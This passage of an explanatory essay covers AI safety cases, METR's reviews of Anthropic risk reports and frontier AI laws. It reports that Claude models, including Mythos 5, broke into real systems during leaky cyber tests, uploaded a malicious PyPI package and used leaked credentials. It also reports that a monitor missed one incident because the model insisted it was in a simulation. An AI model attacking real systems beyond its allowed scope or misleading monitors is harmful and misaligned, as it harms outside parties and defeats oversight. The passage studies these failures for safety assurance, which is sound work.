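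The review led Anthropic to improve its report, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, a right METR wants to end in future arrangements.

Anthropic's later conclusions describe risk only in words. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, the rating was "low". Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

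The evidence was also getting weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report, in which Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

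### What the law requires

Diemert and colleagues report that technical standards or regulations require assurance cases in several older industries. The main frontier AI laws do not require a safety case as such. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and an Illinois law will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

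The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice under the Act comes closer to a safety case, because companies that sign it agree to explain in writing why a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

An audit that checks whether a company followed its own framework could miss a false premise. Haddon-Cave found this weakness in audits of military safety cases.

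### When premises expire

A premise can be true on the day of the decision and false a month later. The developer may update the model or connect it to new tools, or customers may start using it for riskier work. The argument stays valid, but it describes the system and its use as they were when the decision was made.

One remedy is to limit in advance which models the case covers. Anthropic (2025) listed the conditions a later model had to meet to fall under its pilot report. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise notes that it and Anthropic's February report apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so not to Mythos Preview.

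The conditions have to include how people use the model. In one of the eight pathways in the sabotage report, a Claude model undermines research at another large AI developer. METR wanted Anthropic to state the premise that no other major developer uses a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. If one started using Claude at scale, the argument about that pathway would be much weaker, even though Claude had not changed.

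A case can also name the observations that would void each premise. For the cyber case, they might be:

| Premise | Observation that would void it |
|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than 8 of the 40 hacking tasks | An updated version solves 8 or more |
| Attackers have no better tools than the testers had | Someone releases software that raises the model's score |
| Only vetted companies can use the model | The developer opens access to the public, or a thief copies the weights |
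| Nobody has used AI for a new kind of attack | Monitoring finds such an attack |

The developer should also name the person who will watch for each observation and say what will happen if it occurs, such as withdrawing the model until someone has repaired the case. METR found that Anthropic's report made too few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic also didn't say how often the model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that it had dangerous goals.

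### Tests that were not sealed off

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a basic premise of some of its cybersecurity tests had been false. The reasoning behind the tests can be set out like this:

1. The test environment has no connection to the internet.
2. A model without a connection cannot reach outside computers.
3. Therefore the model cannot attack outside computers during the test.

The argument is valid, but its first line was false because a misconfiguration had left some environments connected to the internet. The conclusion was also false. Anthropic reported in September that four Claude models had broken into real systems in a total of seven runs. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released versions.

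In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which turned up no further cases of similar severity. The first three incidents involved only six runs, so a person who read a thousand of the 141,000 transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them all.

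Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

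The last kind failed because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. All of these monitors look for bad behaviour, so they would reveal the open connection only after a model had misused it. A simpler check would be a program inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside server before and during every run, and stops the test if it succeeds. This would test the premise directly, whatever the model did or wrote.

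Anthropic's first explanation contained another doubtful premise. In July, citing the models' written reasoning, it said that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

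Anthropic had estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, and it cited the incidents as its reason for raising that estimate to low. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Another false premise lasted longer. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, and that its discovery led the company to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk.

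### Assessing the decision-maker's understanding

Executives can approve a case without understanding which premises it depends on. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can write a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through. In August 2026 they proposed making the decision-maker's understanding an explicit part of the decision and letting others assess it.

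Their method uses two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, sets out what a person needs to understand and why that is enough. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the purpose.

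A simplification like this still makes a deductive argument unsound if it is a premise. The author can avoid this by stating how large the error may be. For example, "The tests match real attacks" is false, but "the model's success rate in real attacks is within five percentage points of its test score" could be true, and people can look for evidence against it.

The second document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. The evidence comes from testing whether they can explain the material, reason with it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it, and revise their view. The decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

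Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the imaginary robotics firm that wanted to build on DeepMind's case and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The method led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them, so we don't know whether people who pass would make better decisions. A good question to include would be which claims lose their support if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet.
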